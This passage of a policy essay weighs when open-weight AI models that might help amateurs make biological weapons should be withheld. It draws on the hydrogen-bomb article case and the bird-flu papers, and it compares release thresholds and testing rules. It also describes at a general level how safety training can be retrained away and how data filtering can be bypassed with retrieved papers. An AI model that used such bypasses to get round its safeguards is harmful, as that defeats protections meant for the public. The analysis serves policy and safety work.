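Two opposing risks cancel out only if people have no better reason to believe in one than in the other. Manson's imaginary catastrophes meet that condition, since anyone can invent as many as they like for either side. But past pandemics, failed attacks and trials with novices all provide some evidence of the danger from a model with proven biological abilities, though the laboratory results are weak.

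The catastrophes that people expect from withholding a model are more remote. For Howard's fears to come true, most developers would have to withhold their models, competition among the rest would have to fail, and governments would have to let a few companies surpass them in power. One developer's decision has little effect on any of this. There is good evidence that open weights help defenders in computer security, but vaccine designers could get most of the same help from a vetted closed service.

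The effect of release on the risk of AI takeover could be larger than all its other effects, but its direction is unclear. If it could be anything from 500,000 lives saved to 500,000 lost, with neither direction more likely, it averages zero, and the expected deaths from pandemics still count against release. Greenblatt would say that safety research and public awareness give him a reason to expect a benefit. That is a fair reason, but it depends on researchers using large open models more than they seem to have by 2025, and on companies continuing to refuse them good access to closed models.

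The better evidence therefore favours withholding a model that gives amateurs substantial help with biological weapons, provided no similar model is already public and researchers can get most of the benefits through a closed service. For a model without such abilities, there is little evidence that either releasing or withholding it would lead to catastrophe, so its ordinary benefits are a good enough reason to publish it.

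## Information that societies already restrict

Governments, courts and scientific advisers have all tried to keep particular pieces of true information from being published, and not all of these attempts look absurd. Yet critics of the tail-risk argument usually reject it because it would justify restricting knowledge, which they treat as absurd.

Even people who favour openness accept many exceptions. Courts keep some evidence from juries, hospitals protect patients' anonymity, and nobody may look up how a neighbour voted. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all that a skilled person needs, and sometimes it is enough to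 learn that a thing can be done. An attention hazard comes from pointing at something already public, which can help an attacker with countless options find the most promising ones. Bostrom catalogues these hazards but doesn't weigh them against the benefits of openness.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 the freelance writer Howard Morland finished an article for The Progressive, a Wisconsin magazine, on how a hydrogen bomb works. He and his editor, Erwin Knoll, wanted to show that official secrecy protected nobody and kept citizens out of the debate about nuclear weapons. The magazine asked the Department of Energy to check the draft for accuracy. The department asked it to remove the technical portions, the magazine refused, and the government sued.

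In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin stopped *The Progressive* from publishing portions of an article about the hydrogen bomb. He relied mainly on the Atomic Energy Act, which forbids anyone to disclose data on the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons with reason to believe that it will be used to injure the United States or to give another country an advantage.

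The magazine argued that any diligent person could find the same facts, which is a version of the availability claim. Warren accepted that some of the facts were public, but found that nobody had published a correct description of the American design. He also gave weight to the skill it had taken to select and combine the relevant facts. Defenders of the tail-risk argument say a model provides much the same help. His evidence that the information was hard to get was weaker. He noted that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American one, but he also said that building one takes a large, sophisticated industry, which could explain the small number just as well.

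Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. When the defence said that other countries would get the bomb eventually, he replied that time can be very important with weapons of mass destruction.

He then compared the two mistakes he might make. Wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, but people can repeal bad laws and correct judges' errors. Wrongly letting it publish "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He called this difference the "disparity of risk".

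This is a tail-risk argument, including the point about irreversibility, and a federal judge acted on it. It also has the usual weakness, since Warren put no probability on annihilation and the same comparison would have let him suppress anything that might conceivably contribute to a nuclear war. His other findings kept the ruling narrow. The act covers only certain nuclear data, his order covered only the technical portions, and he saw no reason why the public needed those portions to debate nuclear policy.

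The order didn't last. MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc* recounts that newspapers published the secret information, the government dropped its case, and The Progressive printed the article in November 1979. The lawsuit had also created an attention hazard by publicly showing that officials thought Morland's article was worth suppressing. Bostrom gives a milder example, the "rather dull" memoir *Spycatcher*, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

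### Bomb recipes and the person who shares them

Within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, someone posted a recipe for a similar bomb online, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003). Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed up to 20 years in prison for anyone who taught bomb-making, or distributed information about it, intending or knowing that it would be used for a crime. The Senate approved her amendment that June. House and Senate negotiators replaced it with a Justice Department study, and removed the proposal from defence bills in each of the next two years.

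Some opponents of the proposal worried about its effect on legitimate teaching. Senator Orrin Hatch pointed out that explosives manufacturers teach people to make and use their products. Others doubted that the proposal was compatible with the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

The Justice Department reported in 1997 that anyone could easily find detailed bombmaking instructions in reference books, in underground publications and on the internet, and that criminals appeared to have used them. Even so, it recommended a law to punish people who spread the information for criminal ends, without removing the publications or restricting "wholly legitimate publication and teaching".

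Congress passed a revised version in 1999. The law makes it a crime to distribute instructions intending that someone use them in a federal crime of violence, or to give them to a person the distributor knows intends to commit such a crime. It covers instructions for ordinary bombs and for weapons of mass destruction, including biological weapons.

Feinstein's first version could have applied to someone who merely knew that the information would be used for some crime. The publisher of a popular chemistry book might be fairly sure of that, and so might the developer of an open model with millions of users. The 1999 law applies to a distributor without criminal intent only if they know that a particular recipient plans to use the information for a crime. Publishing a textbook doesn't meet that test, and on its face, neither does publishing a model's weights.

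The Supreme Court has gone further in protecting speech. In a 2002 case on a different subject, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, it held that the government may not ban speech just because it "increases the chance an unlawful act will be committed" one day. The ruling comes close to rejecting Δp, the added probability of catastrophe, as a sufficient ground for a ban. But it limits only governments, so a developer may still withhold its own model for that reason.

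Matsakis (2023), in *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*, draws the parallel with AI and says the 1999 law "seemingly wasn't very effective". Bomb recipes did stay on the internet, but Congress wrote the law to punish certain people for sharing them, so the recipes' availability is a poor measure of its success.

### The bird flu papers

In late 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. They had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. The natural virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but didn't spread from person to person.

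American officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers. In December it unanimously recommended that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that the board's main reason was that the benefits to science and public health did not justify the risk of misuse. The board's chair said the members did not mean to keep the details from people who legitimately needed them, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*.

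The board could only advise; it had no legal authority over the articles (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* notes that there was also no precedent for withholding publicly funded results after researchers had submitted them.

In March 2012 the board reversed itself, voting unanimously to publish one revised paper in full and 12 to 6 for the other. Both appeared that year. Members had come to think the work was less dangerous than it first seemed. Ken Berns, a board member, gave a more practical reason in *One Study, Two Paths*. There was no good international system for getting the withheld details to the people who needed them, and no agency was willing to run one.

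Redaction could have reduced only the data hazard, because Fouchier had already made the idea public when he announced at a conference in September 2011 that the experiment worked. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) warn in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that late attempts at secrecy can backfire, because the controversy publicises the information and shows attackers what experts fear.

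The developer of a closed model can let vetted researchers use the model without giving them the weights, so it doesn't face Berns's problem in the same form.

### When scientists decide for themselves

A 2018 paper on horsepox raised a similar worry, but nobody restricted it. Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans reported in *PLOS ONE* that they had recreated horsepox, a virus thought to be extinct in nature, from manufactured DNA. They presented the work as a step towards a better smallpox vaccine. Critics replied that the paper made it easier to bring back smallpox, a close relative of horsepox that killed about 30% of the people it infected. The journal's committee on research with possible harmful uses reviewed the paper and allowed publication in full.

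The main worry was an idea hazard as well as a data hazard, because the paper showed that a small team could do this. Its defenders could answer that other scientists had already made smaller viruses from synthetic DNA, so specialists expected it to be possible. That answer is stronger if the potential attackers are a few experts than if they are many amateurs. Lewis and colleagues explain that sophisticated attackers will probably make an easy discovery themselves, while many unskilled ones would never make it without help.

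Secrecy can also do harm. In 2013, researchers withheld the genetic sequence of what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, because they thought no existing antitoxin worked against it. According to Lewis and colleagues, this severely limited the number of laboratories that could work on a treatment. The secrecy also made it harder to discover that the danger was exaggerated. When other laboratories did get samples, their results contradicted the claims that the toxin differed so much from known types and that existing antitoxins failed against it.

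### American policy by 2026

After the bird flu dispute, the American government focused on deciding which experiments to fund, before there were any results to suppress. Epstein describes a 2013 framework that allowed federal funding for similar bird flu experiments only if the researchers expected to share their findings widely, which ruled out experiments whose results would be too dangerous to share.

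They also had to show that the virus could arise naturally. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle. If a virus is very unlikely to appear outside a laboratory, research on it creates a danger and does little good, because without the research people would hardly need protection from it. He criticises the government's 2024 policy for dropping the principle.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace the 2024 policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The new version, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came more than ten months late. It ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, defined as work that could seriously harm society and that produces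 any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. Recreating an extinct pathogen is another of the seven, but the funding ban would not have covered the horsepox team, which worked in Canada with private money.

The policy is much less strict about publication. An "information hazard" can count as a serious harm, but stricter review is optional for journal editors, who "could consider" it when they receive a worrying paper. The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even research that designs new pathogens, unless it involves a country, institution or person the government considers a concern. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the government will set up a group to watch developments in AI and biology instead of banning AI in such research.

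Scientists had mixed reactions. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules feared the vague wording would cause confusion. Experts warned in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Harvard Medical School reports that by late November the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had not issued its own detailed requirements, and that work it had already identified as potentially dangerous remained paused.

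The government is also tightening control of materials. From July 2027, researchers with NIH funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow a national screening policy, according to Harvard Medical School's summary. So in biology, American officials restrict experiments and materials far more than information. This fits Howard's view that governments should secure the places where misuse becomes physical.

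### Which features made a restriction acceptable

The cases share some features, but no case has all of them.

| Information | Could it help cause mass deaths? | Did the publisher's purpose matter? | Legitimate uses of the details | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb design | Yes | No | Very few | Stopped for months, then published |
| Bomb-making instructions | Rarely | Yes | Many | Legal unless shared for violence |
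| Bird flu experiments | Yes | No | Some | Published in full |
| Horsepox synthesis | Yes, through smallpox | No | Some | Published in full |
| Botulinum toxin sequence | Unlikely | No | Some | Authors withheld it |

All five cases concern specific technical content, but the people deciding them considered different things. Mining and demolition companies need explosives, so Congress made the crime depend on what the person sharing the instructions intended or knew. Hardly anyone outside a weapons programme needs the design of a hydrogen bomb, so Morland's peaceful purpose didn't protect him. The possible harm from the bird flu and horsepox papers was extreme, but the researchers meant well and the work had some medical value. The advisers and editors eventually allowed publication.

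These precedents count against the claim that all knowledge must be free. Few people would object to prosecuting a man who taught his friend to build a bomb for an attack they had discussed. A defender of the tail-risk argument can therefore hold, without absurdity, that some information should not be published.

But nobody in these disputes proposed closing physics departments or dropping virology from the curriculum. Warren blocked only the technical portions of The Progressive's article, and the biosecurity board wanted to remove only methods from two papers. The defender can cite these cases to support withholding a weapon design, but not to support restricting a library. The cases also give little reason to expect that restrictions will work. The hydrogen bomb information came out anyway, and the attempt to redact the bird flu papers failed within three months.

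### The charge in reverse

Some supporters of openness say that information is neutral and that only the people who misuse it are to blame. This argument also proves too much, because it implies that a newspaper should be free to print a complete, tested design for a weapon that could kill millions.

Few critics accept that conclusion. Even The Progressive's lawyers acknowledged that freedom of the press is not absolute. They argued from the facts of the case that Morland's article wouldn't cause the kind of immediate and irreparable harm that could justify stopping it.

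Most critics would do better to narrow the principle to general-purpose knowledge and tools, roughly as Howard does when he compares models to computers and pens. They then have to explain why generality matters, and the natural explanation is that general tools do a lot of good relative to the harm they cause, while a weapon design does almost none. This is a good reason, but it depends on comparing benefits with harms, as careful defenders of the tail-risk argument do. Critics who use it can no longer reject that comparison in principle and have to argue about how large the benefits and harms are.

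The charge that arguments for open weights also prove too much does not refute the parity argument, because someone can support a ban on weapon designs and still argue that a general model should be treated like universities and search engines.

### Is a model more like a weapon design or an education?

A general model looks mostly like an education on the features that mattered in earlier cases. It has a great many legitimate uses, its developer doesn't intend anyone to commit murder, and a person can't read its weights as instructions. A specialised model for designing viruses would be more like restricted information, because it has few legitimate users and its dangerous uses are close to its purpose.

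But a general model can produce specific content on request. If a public library had a complete weapon design on its shelves, the sensible response would be to remove the design and keep the library open. The comparison with a library therefore helps critics less if a developer can remove the dangerous material from a model and chooses not to.

Developers can try to keep dangerous information out of a model by filtering the training data, removing dangerous texts before the model learns from them. Teaching a finished model to refuse questions leaves the knowledge in the weights, where others can get at it. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good* describes an experiment from the paper *Deep Ignorance*, in which researchers removed material related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models then did little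 better than guessing on tests of dangerous biological knowledge, but kept their general abilities. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

The researchers also tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about biological threats, equivalent to roughly 2,000 long books. The models still scored well below the unfiltered ones. An amateur would struggle to do better, but a well-funded laboratory might. The models were about 400 times smaller than Kimi K3, and the result may not hold at that scale because a much larger model may be better at working out missing facts from the chemistry and biology that remain in its training data.

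The main weakness of filtering is that the model can still use and explain dangerous information if someone supplies it. A user can paste in a paper, or connect the model to a search engine and let it find one. The bird flu and horsepox papers are public, so they are not hard to find. None of the defences tested withstood an attack that combined further training with retrieved documents.

The remaining protection depends on the attacker. A novice may not know which paper to look for or whether a search has found the right one, but a trained virologist probably does. A filtered model can also still help with planning and purchasing.

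Developers also have to decide what counts as dangerous. Lewis and colleagues argue that no "bright lines" separate harmful biological information from the rest, since even research on how a common drug works might help someone make a pathogen resistant to it. If a filter removed only laboratory protocols for the worst pathogens, the model might work out part of what was missing from the textbooks that remained. A broader filter would remove much of microbiology and make the model less useful to doctors and vaccine researchers.

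Wrongly filtering a text does less harm than wrongly censoring it. If a developer leaves a microbiology textbook out of the training data, students can still borrow it and other developers can still use it. The developer can also offer vetted researchers an unfiltered version of the model as a closed service.

Filtering can therefore make an open model more like a general education in the help it gives attackers, but only partly, and mainly when the attackers are unskilled.

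## Where a principled line could be drawn

To answer the charge that the tail-risk argument proves too much, a defender needs a rule for deciding which releases it applies to and a reason for treating those releases differently from others.

A principled rule against releasing some open-weight models must meet four conditions. It must allow virology textbooks, search engines and ordinary science, because prohibiting them is the absurd result that critics object to. It must rule out at least one conceivable release, or the defender has abandoned the tail-risk argument. It must depend on something that affects how much harm or good a release does, and the novelty of AI alone doesn't. Finally, developers must be able to apply it before release, because published weights can't be recalled.

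A rule can easily meet three of these requirements and fail the fourth. "Withhold anything that will cause a pandemic" identifies the right releases for the right reason, but nobody can apply it in advance. "Withhold any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train" is easy to apply and doesn't restrict libraries, but a large amount of computation isn't dangerous in itself, so a critic can fairly ask why that number matters.

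### Floors for probability and harm

One simple rule is to ignore small risks. A developer picks a minimum probability, p*, and withholds a model only if publishing it would raise the yearly chance of a catastrophe by at least that much:

withhold if Δp ≥ p*.

Philosophers have not found a probability floor for ignoring risks that avoids strange results in every case, but a developer might adopt one to avoid having to address every conceivable danger. With a floor of one in 10,000, the tail-risk argument would not count against publishing one more virology textbook.

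The rule goes wrong above the floor because it ignores benefits. Suppose the first good search engine raised the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack by one in 5,000. The rule would have kept it off the internet, however many lives it went on to save. Raising the floor to one in 1,000 would allow the search engine, but it would also allow a model that added one in 2,000. If the attack would kill ten million people, that model would add 5,000 expected deaths a year. Trials also can't measure differences this small, so the developer would have to guess whether a model exceeded the floor.

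Another option is to set a minimum harm, H*, and have the developer consider only catastrophes at least that bad. A well-known example is in California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as one in which the model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. The law requires large developers to publish how they manage such risks and to report serious incidents, but it doesn't ban releases. Anthropic (2026) recommended a federal definition in line with California's in a policy framework it issued in June.

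A minimum-harm threshold helps a developer decide which disasters to consider, but not which releases to withhold. A virology textbook could contribute to the same pandemic as a model could, so using the threshold on its own would mean withholding both. Fifty deaths is also far too low a threshold when a release has large benefits. By the arithmetic of the tail-risk argument, a release that saved 1,000 lives would be worthwhile even if it were certain to lead to an attack that killed 51 people. Counting only single incidents also leaves out harm spread across many smaller ones. A thousand attacks that each killed 20 people would kill 20,000 in total, but none would reach the threshold.

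Another part of California's definition does more to exempt libraries, because it excludes risk from information that people can get in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This puts the availability claim into law and makes the answer depend on marginal risk.

### Choosing a baseline for marginal risk

A marginal-risk rule condemns a release that adds more than some limit, m, to the risk that already exists:

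withhold if p(with the release) − p(baseline) > m.

The developer can fix the baseline at a particular date or set of tools, or let it rise with each new model.

Meta uses something close to a fixed baseline to choose which dangers to track. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in use in July 2026, an outcome must meet four criteria. Testers must be able to simulate a plausible path to it, its effects must be catastrophic, and those effects must be immediate or impossible to remedy. The outcome must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could bring it about at the same scale, cost or level of skill with existing tools other than general-purpose AI. The baseline includes search engines and textbooks but not rival AI models, so a dangerous model from one company doesn't make the same danger acceptable from another.

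Developers use moving baselines too. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that Meta wanted to ensure that open versions of its models didn't add new levels of safety risk. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* compares a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss, deliberately retrained for harmful tasks, with both closed models and the open models already available. The baseline set by open models is now high. According to Lambert's *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026), more than 20 Chinese open models were better than the best Western ones before Meta and Reflection AI announced new models in October 2026.

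A moving baseline makes sense for some purposes. One developer's *Safety Security Framework* (2025) exempts unreleased models from certain weight protections if they are inferior to an open model on the market. A thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free to download.

A moving baseline has a serious flaw when used to decide whether to publish a model. Suppose, with invented figures, that before anyone publishes a capable model, the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that kills ten million people is 0.1%. Ten developers then publish models one after another, and each release raises the existing chance by a quarter. The rule forbids any release that adds more than 0.2 percentage points.

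| Release | Yearly chance afterwards | Added since the previous release | Added since before the first release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125% | 0.025 points | 0.025 points |
| 2 | 0.156% | 0.031 points | 0.056 points |
| 3 | 0.195% | 0.039 points | 0.095 points |
| 4 | 0.244% | 0.049 points | 0.144 points |
| 5 | 0.305% | 0.061 points | 0.205 points |
| 6 | 0.381% | 0.076 points | 0.281 points |
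| 7 | 0.477% | 0.095 points | 0.377 points |
| 8 | 0.596% | 0.119 points | 0.496 points |
| 9 | 0.745% | 0.149 points | 0.645 points |
| 10 | 0.931% | 0.186 points | 0.831 points |

All ten releases pass under a moving baseline, even though expected deaths rise from 10,000 to about 93,000 a year. If the baseline is fixed before the first release, the same limit stops the fifth model.

The fixed baseline has a different fault. Suppose all ten models are public and an eleventh developer has one exactly as capable as the tenth. Withholding it would prevent almost no harm, because attackers can already use the tenth. The fixed baseline would still rule out the release because of a risk that other developers created. A fixed baseline also goes out of date. If DNA suppliers tighten their checks, for example, a model that was dangerous when someone chose the baseline may be much less dangerous now.

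How much risk the fifth developer would prevent by withholding its model depends on whether its rivals would hold back too. If they would, it prevents the risk from the fifth release and all later ones, which is 0.687 points instead of 0.061. So a developer has to consider whether the next company will use its release as the standard for comparison. Reflection AI compared its own model with Kimi K3, which suggests that this does happen.

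A government could instead cap the total. A cap of 0.2 points would allow the first four releases and none of the others. Someone would then have to decide which companies may use the allowance, and developers in other countries would have to accept the decision.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, offer a more modest remedy. They warn that small increases in risk can compound even when each release looks acceptable, and they want developers to review periodically whether the trend calls for a different threshold. But they also recommend lighter checks for open models well below the best closed ones. If closed models keep improving, a model that would have required the most intensive checks one year could qualify for light ones a few years later, even though it would be just as useful to an attacker. Their framework also has absolute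 "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes, which should catch such a model if somebody tests it thoroughly enough to find that it crosses them.

### Comparing harm with benefit

The relative test, which some critics would accept, condemns a release that multiplies the chance of catastrophe (by h) more than it multiplies useful work (by g):

withhold if h > g.

This test ignores the scale of the harm and the good, and a developer can pass it by building a dangerous tool into a useful one. A program for designing viruses that multiplies the chance of catastrophe by five and helps hardly anyone else would fail. If the developer builds that program into a general assistant that multiplies useful work by six, the package passes, although an attacker gets exactly the same help from it.

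The rule in the original tail-risk argument compares totals:

withhold if Δp × H > B.

A cost-benefit test spares textbooks and search engines because they do far more good than harm. But the figures it requires are hard to estimate. Suppose experts agree only that a release adds between one in a million and one in 1,000 to the chance of a catastrophe that kills ten million people. The added expected deaths are between 10 and 10,000. If publishing would save 1,000 lives, a developer who favors the release and a campaigner who opposes it can each choose an estimate within that range to support their position.

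The comparison also leaves out the options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Suppose that each year a complete model would save 15,000 lives and cause 10,000 expected deaths. It passes the test, with a net 5,000 lives saved. But a version trained without virology would save 14,000 lives and cause only 1,000 expected deaths, for a net 13,000 lives saved, which is 8,000 more per year than the complete model.

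A better version therefore compares a release with the best safer option. B becomes the benefit people would lose under that option, and Δp the risk it would avoid. In this example, publishing the complete model instead of the filtered one would save 1,000 more lives but cause 9,000 more deaths, so the developer should publish the filtered model.

### Testing before release

Amodei's proposal to test all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, is easier to apply in advance. In Anthropic's July statement, he proposed using the results to decide whether open models are more dangerous, rather than assuming the answer. He thought such testing would have to be global, and that China might agree to limited cooperation on biological weapons because cooperating is in its interest too.

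As a rule for release, this becomes:

withhold if s(M′) ≥ s*,

where M′ is the model after testers have retrained it to comply with any request, s is its score and s* is the highest acceptable score. Testers need to retrain an open model because attackers can do the same. Tse and colleagues make a similar recommendation, and conclude that open models should have lower thresholds than closed ones.

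Suppose, for illustration, that a model with no safeguards would add a one in 2,000 chance of catastrophe each year. Offering it only as a closed service would remove 95% of that risk, leaving a one in 40,000 chance. If the highest acceptable risk is one in 10,000 a year, the developer may offer the model as a closed service but may not publish its weights. The same limit applies to both kinds of release, so the rule isn't biased against open models.

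But a test doesn't determine where to put the line. If s* is an expert's score on a written exam, all 13 open models that Reflection AI compared on knowledge of potential weapons pathogens have crossed it, and an exam score is weak grounds for ruling out so many models. A line based on laboratory work would be closer to the actual danger, but it could easily be too low. In the Massachusetts trial, about one in 15 novices finished the core tasks with the internet alone, so a rule against anything that enables a few novices to do this would also prohibit search engines.

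So the line has to be well above what people can already do without the model. How far above depends on the harm an attack would do and the benefits of release. A developer who adopts testing still has to weigh that harm against those benefits at least once, when choosing s*.

Laws often use the amount of computation used in training to decide which models to test. In its June framework, Anthropic proposed covering developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train, if the company also earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. A rule like this excludes textbooks only because they are not trained models. Anthropic treats the figures as a proxy for dangerous capabilities, and expects that falling training costs may call for a threshold based on the capabilities themselves. Under the proposed rule, a small company could publish a dangerous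 model and not be covered because it meets neither financial threshold.

Anthropic also described an agency that could stop a developer from deploying further models and, in extreme cases, restrict access to models already in use. Restricting access can stop a closed service but does little about copies of an open model that people have already downloaded, so the agency would have to act mostly before release when a model is open.

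### What companies do now

Meta's decisions in 2026 combine several of these rules. In July, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) described a model that, without safeguards, might have reached the company's "high" threshold for chemical and biological risks and for cybersecurity. Under Meta's policy, "high" means the model could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, and Meta may deploy such a model only after safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". Meta concluded that several layers of safeguards had done so, and it released the model.

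In August, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a less advanced model, and promised an open version of Muse Spark. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026) described this as a return to Meta's old strategy. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that an independent board would approve Meta's safety criteria for releases and review whether releases met them.

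Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October. It has 816 billion weights and can run on two high-end desktop computers, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Meta gave it extra safety training because its weights would be public, and reported that it met the company's thresholds for release. The announcement doesn't report what the model can do after someone removes that training, which is the important question for an open model. Meta refers readers to a separate document for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report.

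Meta kept a stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed. Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Alexandr Wang, who runs the company's AI work, cited security and performance as reasons. So one of the largest supporters of open models also thinks some models should stay closed, although its motives may be partly commercial.

Tse and colleagues propose three risk tiers. They are from Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.3. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even if someone strips the model's safeguards, and the developer publishes the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer releases the model in stages, or gives access only to vetted users or through a hosted service. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. They want developers to consider a model's abilities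 together with how people will use it, who might misuse it, and how well society could withstand the harm. A model that is too dangerous to publish this year could therefore become acceptable after a country improves its defences.

Z.ai built its reputation on open models, so its support for stricter thresholds on them is harder to dismiss as an attempt to hurt competitors. But the tiers are voluntary, and "broadly acceptable" leaves much to the developer's judgement.

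In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) also favour tiers, but they put the burden of proof on developers, who should open an advanced model only if credible evidence shows that they can effectively mitigate its risks. Applied strictly, this rule could keep every very capable model closed, because nobody has yet found safeguards that reliably survive retraining. They also point out that without common standards, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

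The European Union's AI Act exempts open models from some duties, but the exemption does not cover frontier models, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

### Five cases

The table applies each rule separately to five cases. The verdicts are judgements, and "unclear" means that reasonable people could disagree on the available evidence. The search engine is the first good one, as it was at launch. The pathogen paper is one of the 2012 bird flu papers before publication, and the current open model is Muse Spark Open. The hypothetical model could guide an unskilled person all the way to a mass-casualty weapon.

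| Rule | Virology textbook | Search engine | Pathogen paper | Current open model | Hypothetical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum probability (one in 10,000 a year) | Publish | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Withhold |
| Minimum harm (more than 50 deaths) | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |
| Marginal risk, moving baseline | Publish | Unclear | Unclear | Probably publish | Withhold, unless a similar model is public |
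| Marginal risk, fixed baseline | Publish | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Withhold |
| Help for harm against useful work | Publish | Publish | Probably withhold | Probably publish | Unclear |
| Expected harm against benefit | Publish | Publish | Unclear | Probably publish | Withhold |
| Capability test with novices | Publish | Publish, if the line is high enough | Publish | Unclear | Withhold |

The minimum-harm rule proves too much, as critics say the tail-risk argument does. It rules out all five because each could conceivably contribute to more than 50 deaths. Anyone who opposes a release merely because it might contribute to a pandemic is using this rule, knowingly or not.

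The relative test can also fail, by being too permissive. The hypothetical model might be so useful to everyone else that it passes, even though hardly anyone would want it published.

Comparing expected harm with benefit gives the most plausible verdicts, and testing gives verdicts almost as plausible. Tests with novices clear the pathogen paper because a novice could do little with it. A trained virologist could do much more, so a developer also needs to test with skilled people.

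The rules give different results for the current open model mainly because their baselines differ. Several strong Chinese models were already public when Meta released its own, which weakens the case against that release but doesn't show that the whole series of releases was safe.

### A rule that combines them

Testing can be done before release but needs a reason for its threshold, and the comparison of harm with benefit supplies a reason but lacks measurements. The two can support each other. A developer should withhold a model's weights if both of the following are true:

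1. Tests of a version retrained to comply give positive evidence that it takes people much closer to a mass-casualty weapon than what is already public.
2. On the best available estimates, the expected harm that the developer would avoid by choosing the best safer option is greater than the benefit that people would lose.

The safer option might be a filtered model, a closed service for vetted users, or a delay. Amodei also mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in modules, which might make open models safer. To deal with compounding, the developer should count the later releases that its decision makes more likely, and an outside body should track the total.

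This rule isn't specific to AI. A new virology textbook passes because nobody has evidence that it takes readers closer to a weapon than existing textbooks do. A search engine passes because people would lose a great deal without it, though it would have to remove any page that contained a complete weapon design. The hypothetical model fails unless its benefits depend on public weights to an extraordinary degree.

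Universities are a harder comparison, because a microbiology degree brings some students much closer to being able to make a weapon. They still pass the test because no safer option would preserve most of the benefit.

Because the rule requires positive evidence of danger, it will sometimes allow a developer to publish a model with a dangerous ability that the tests missed. A defender of the tail-risk argument who finds that unacceptable could withhold any model that might have such an ability. But nobody can rule out every unknown danger from a search engine or a new scientific discovery either, so requiring proof of safety would block those too, and the argument would again prove too much.

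The second condition still depends on estimates, so people will disagree about models near the line. They should disagree less about the extremes, such as a model that would let most novices make a pandemic virus and one that gives no more help than the internet does.

### A line without a sharp edge

Phrases such as "much closer" are vague. A critic could argue that if a model that gives a little help is safe to publish, then so is one that gives very slightly more, and so on until the developer has to publish the hypothetical model. This argument has the same form as an ancient puzzle, in which taking one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap, so it seems that even a single grain must be a heap.

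The conclusion is false in both cases, even though nobody can point to the step where things change. Many countries have a legal limit for alcohol in a driver's blood. A driver just above the limit is no more dangerous than one just below it, but a driver who can barely stand is far more dangerous than a sober one. Anyone who applies a marginal-risk rule with a moving baseline makes the heap mistake, because they approve each small step without considering the total increase in risk.

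The vagueness of the boundary therefore doesn't show that the hypothetical model is like a textbook, or justify putting the line anywhere a developer likes. Legislators can defend a drink-driving limit with crash records, which support a range of limits but not every possible one. Nobody has comparable records of AI-assisted pandemics, so a developer has to rely on weaker evidence, such as trials, past attacks and expert judgement. The developer should be able to explain why its line isn't twice or half as strict.

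Because a developer can release weights later but cannot recall them, it should choose the stricter end of the range when the evidence leaves real doubt, particularly if little would be lost by waiting.

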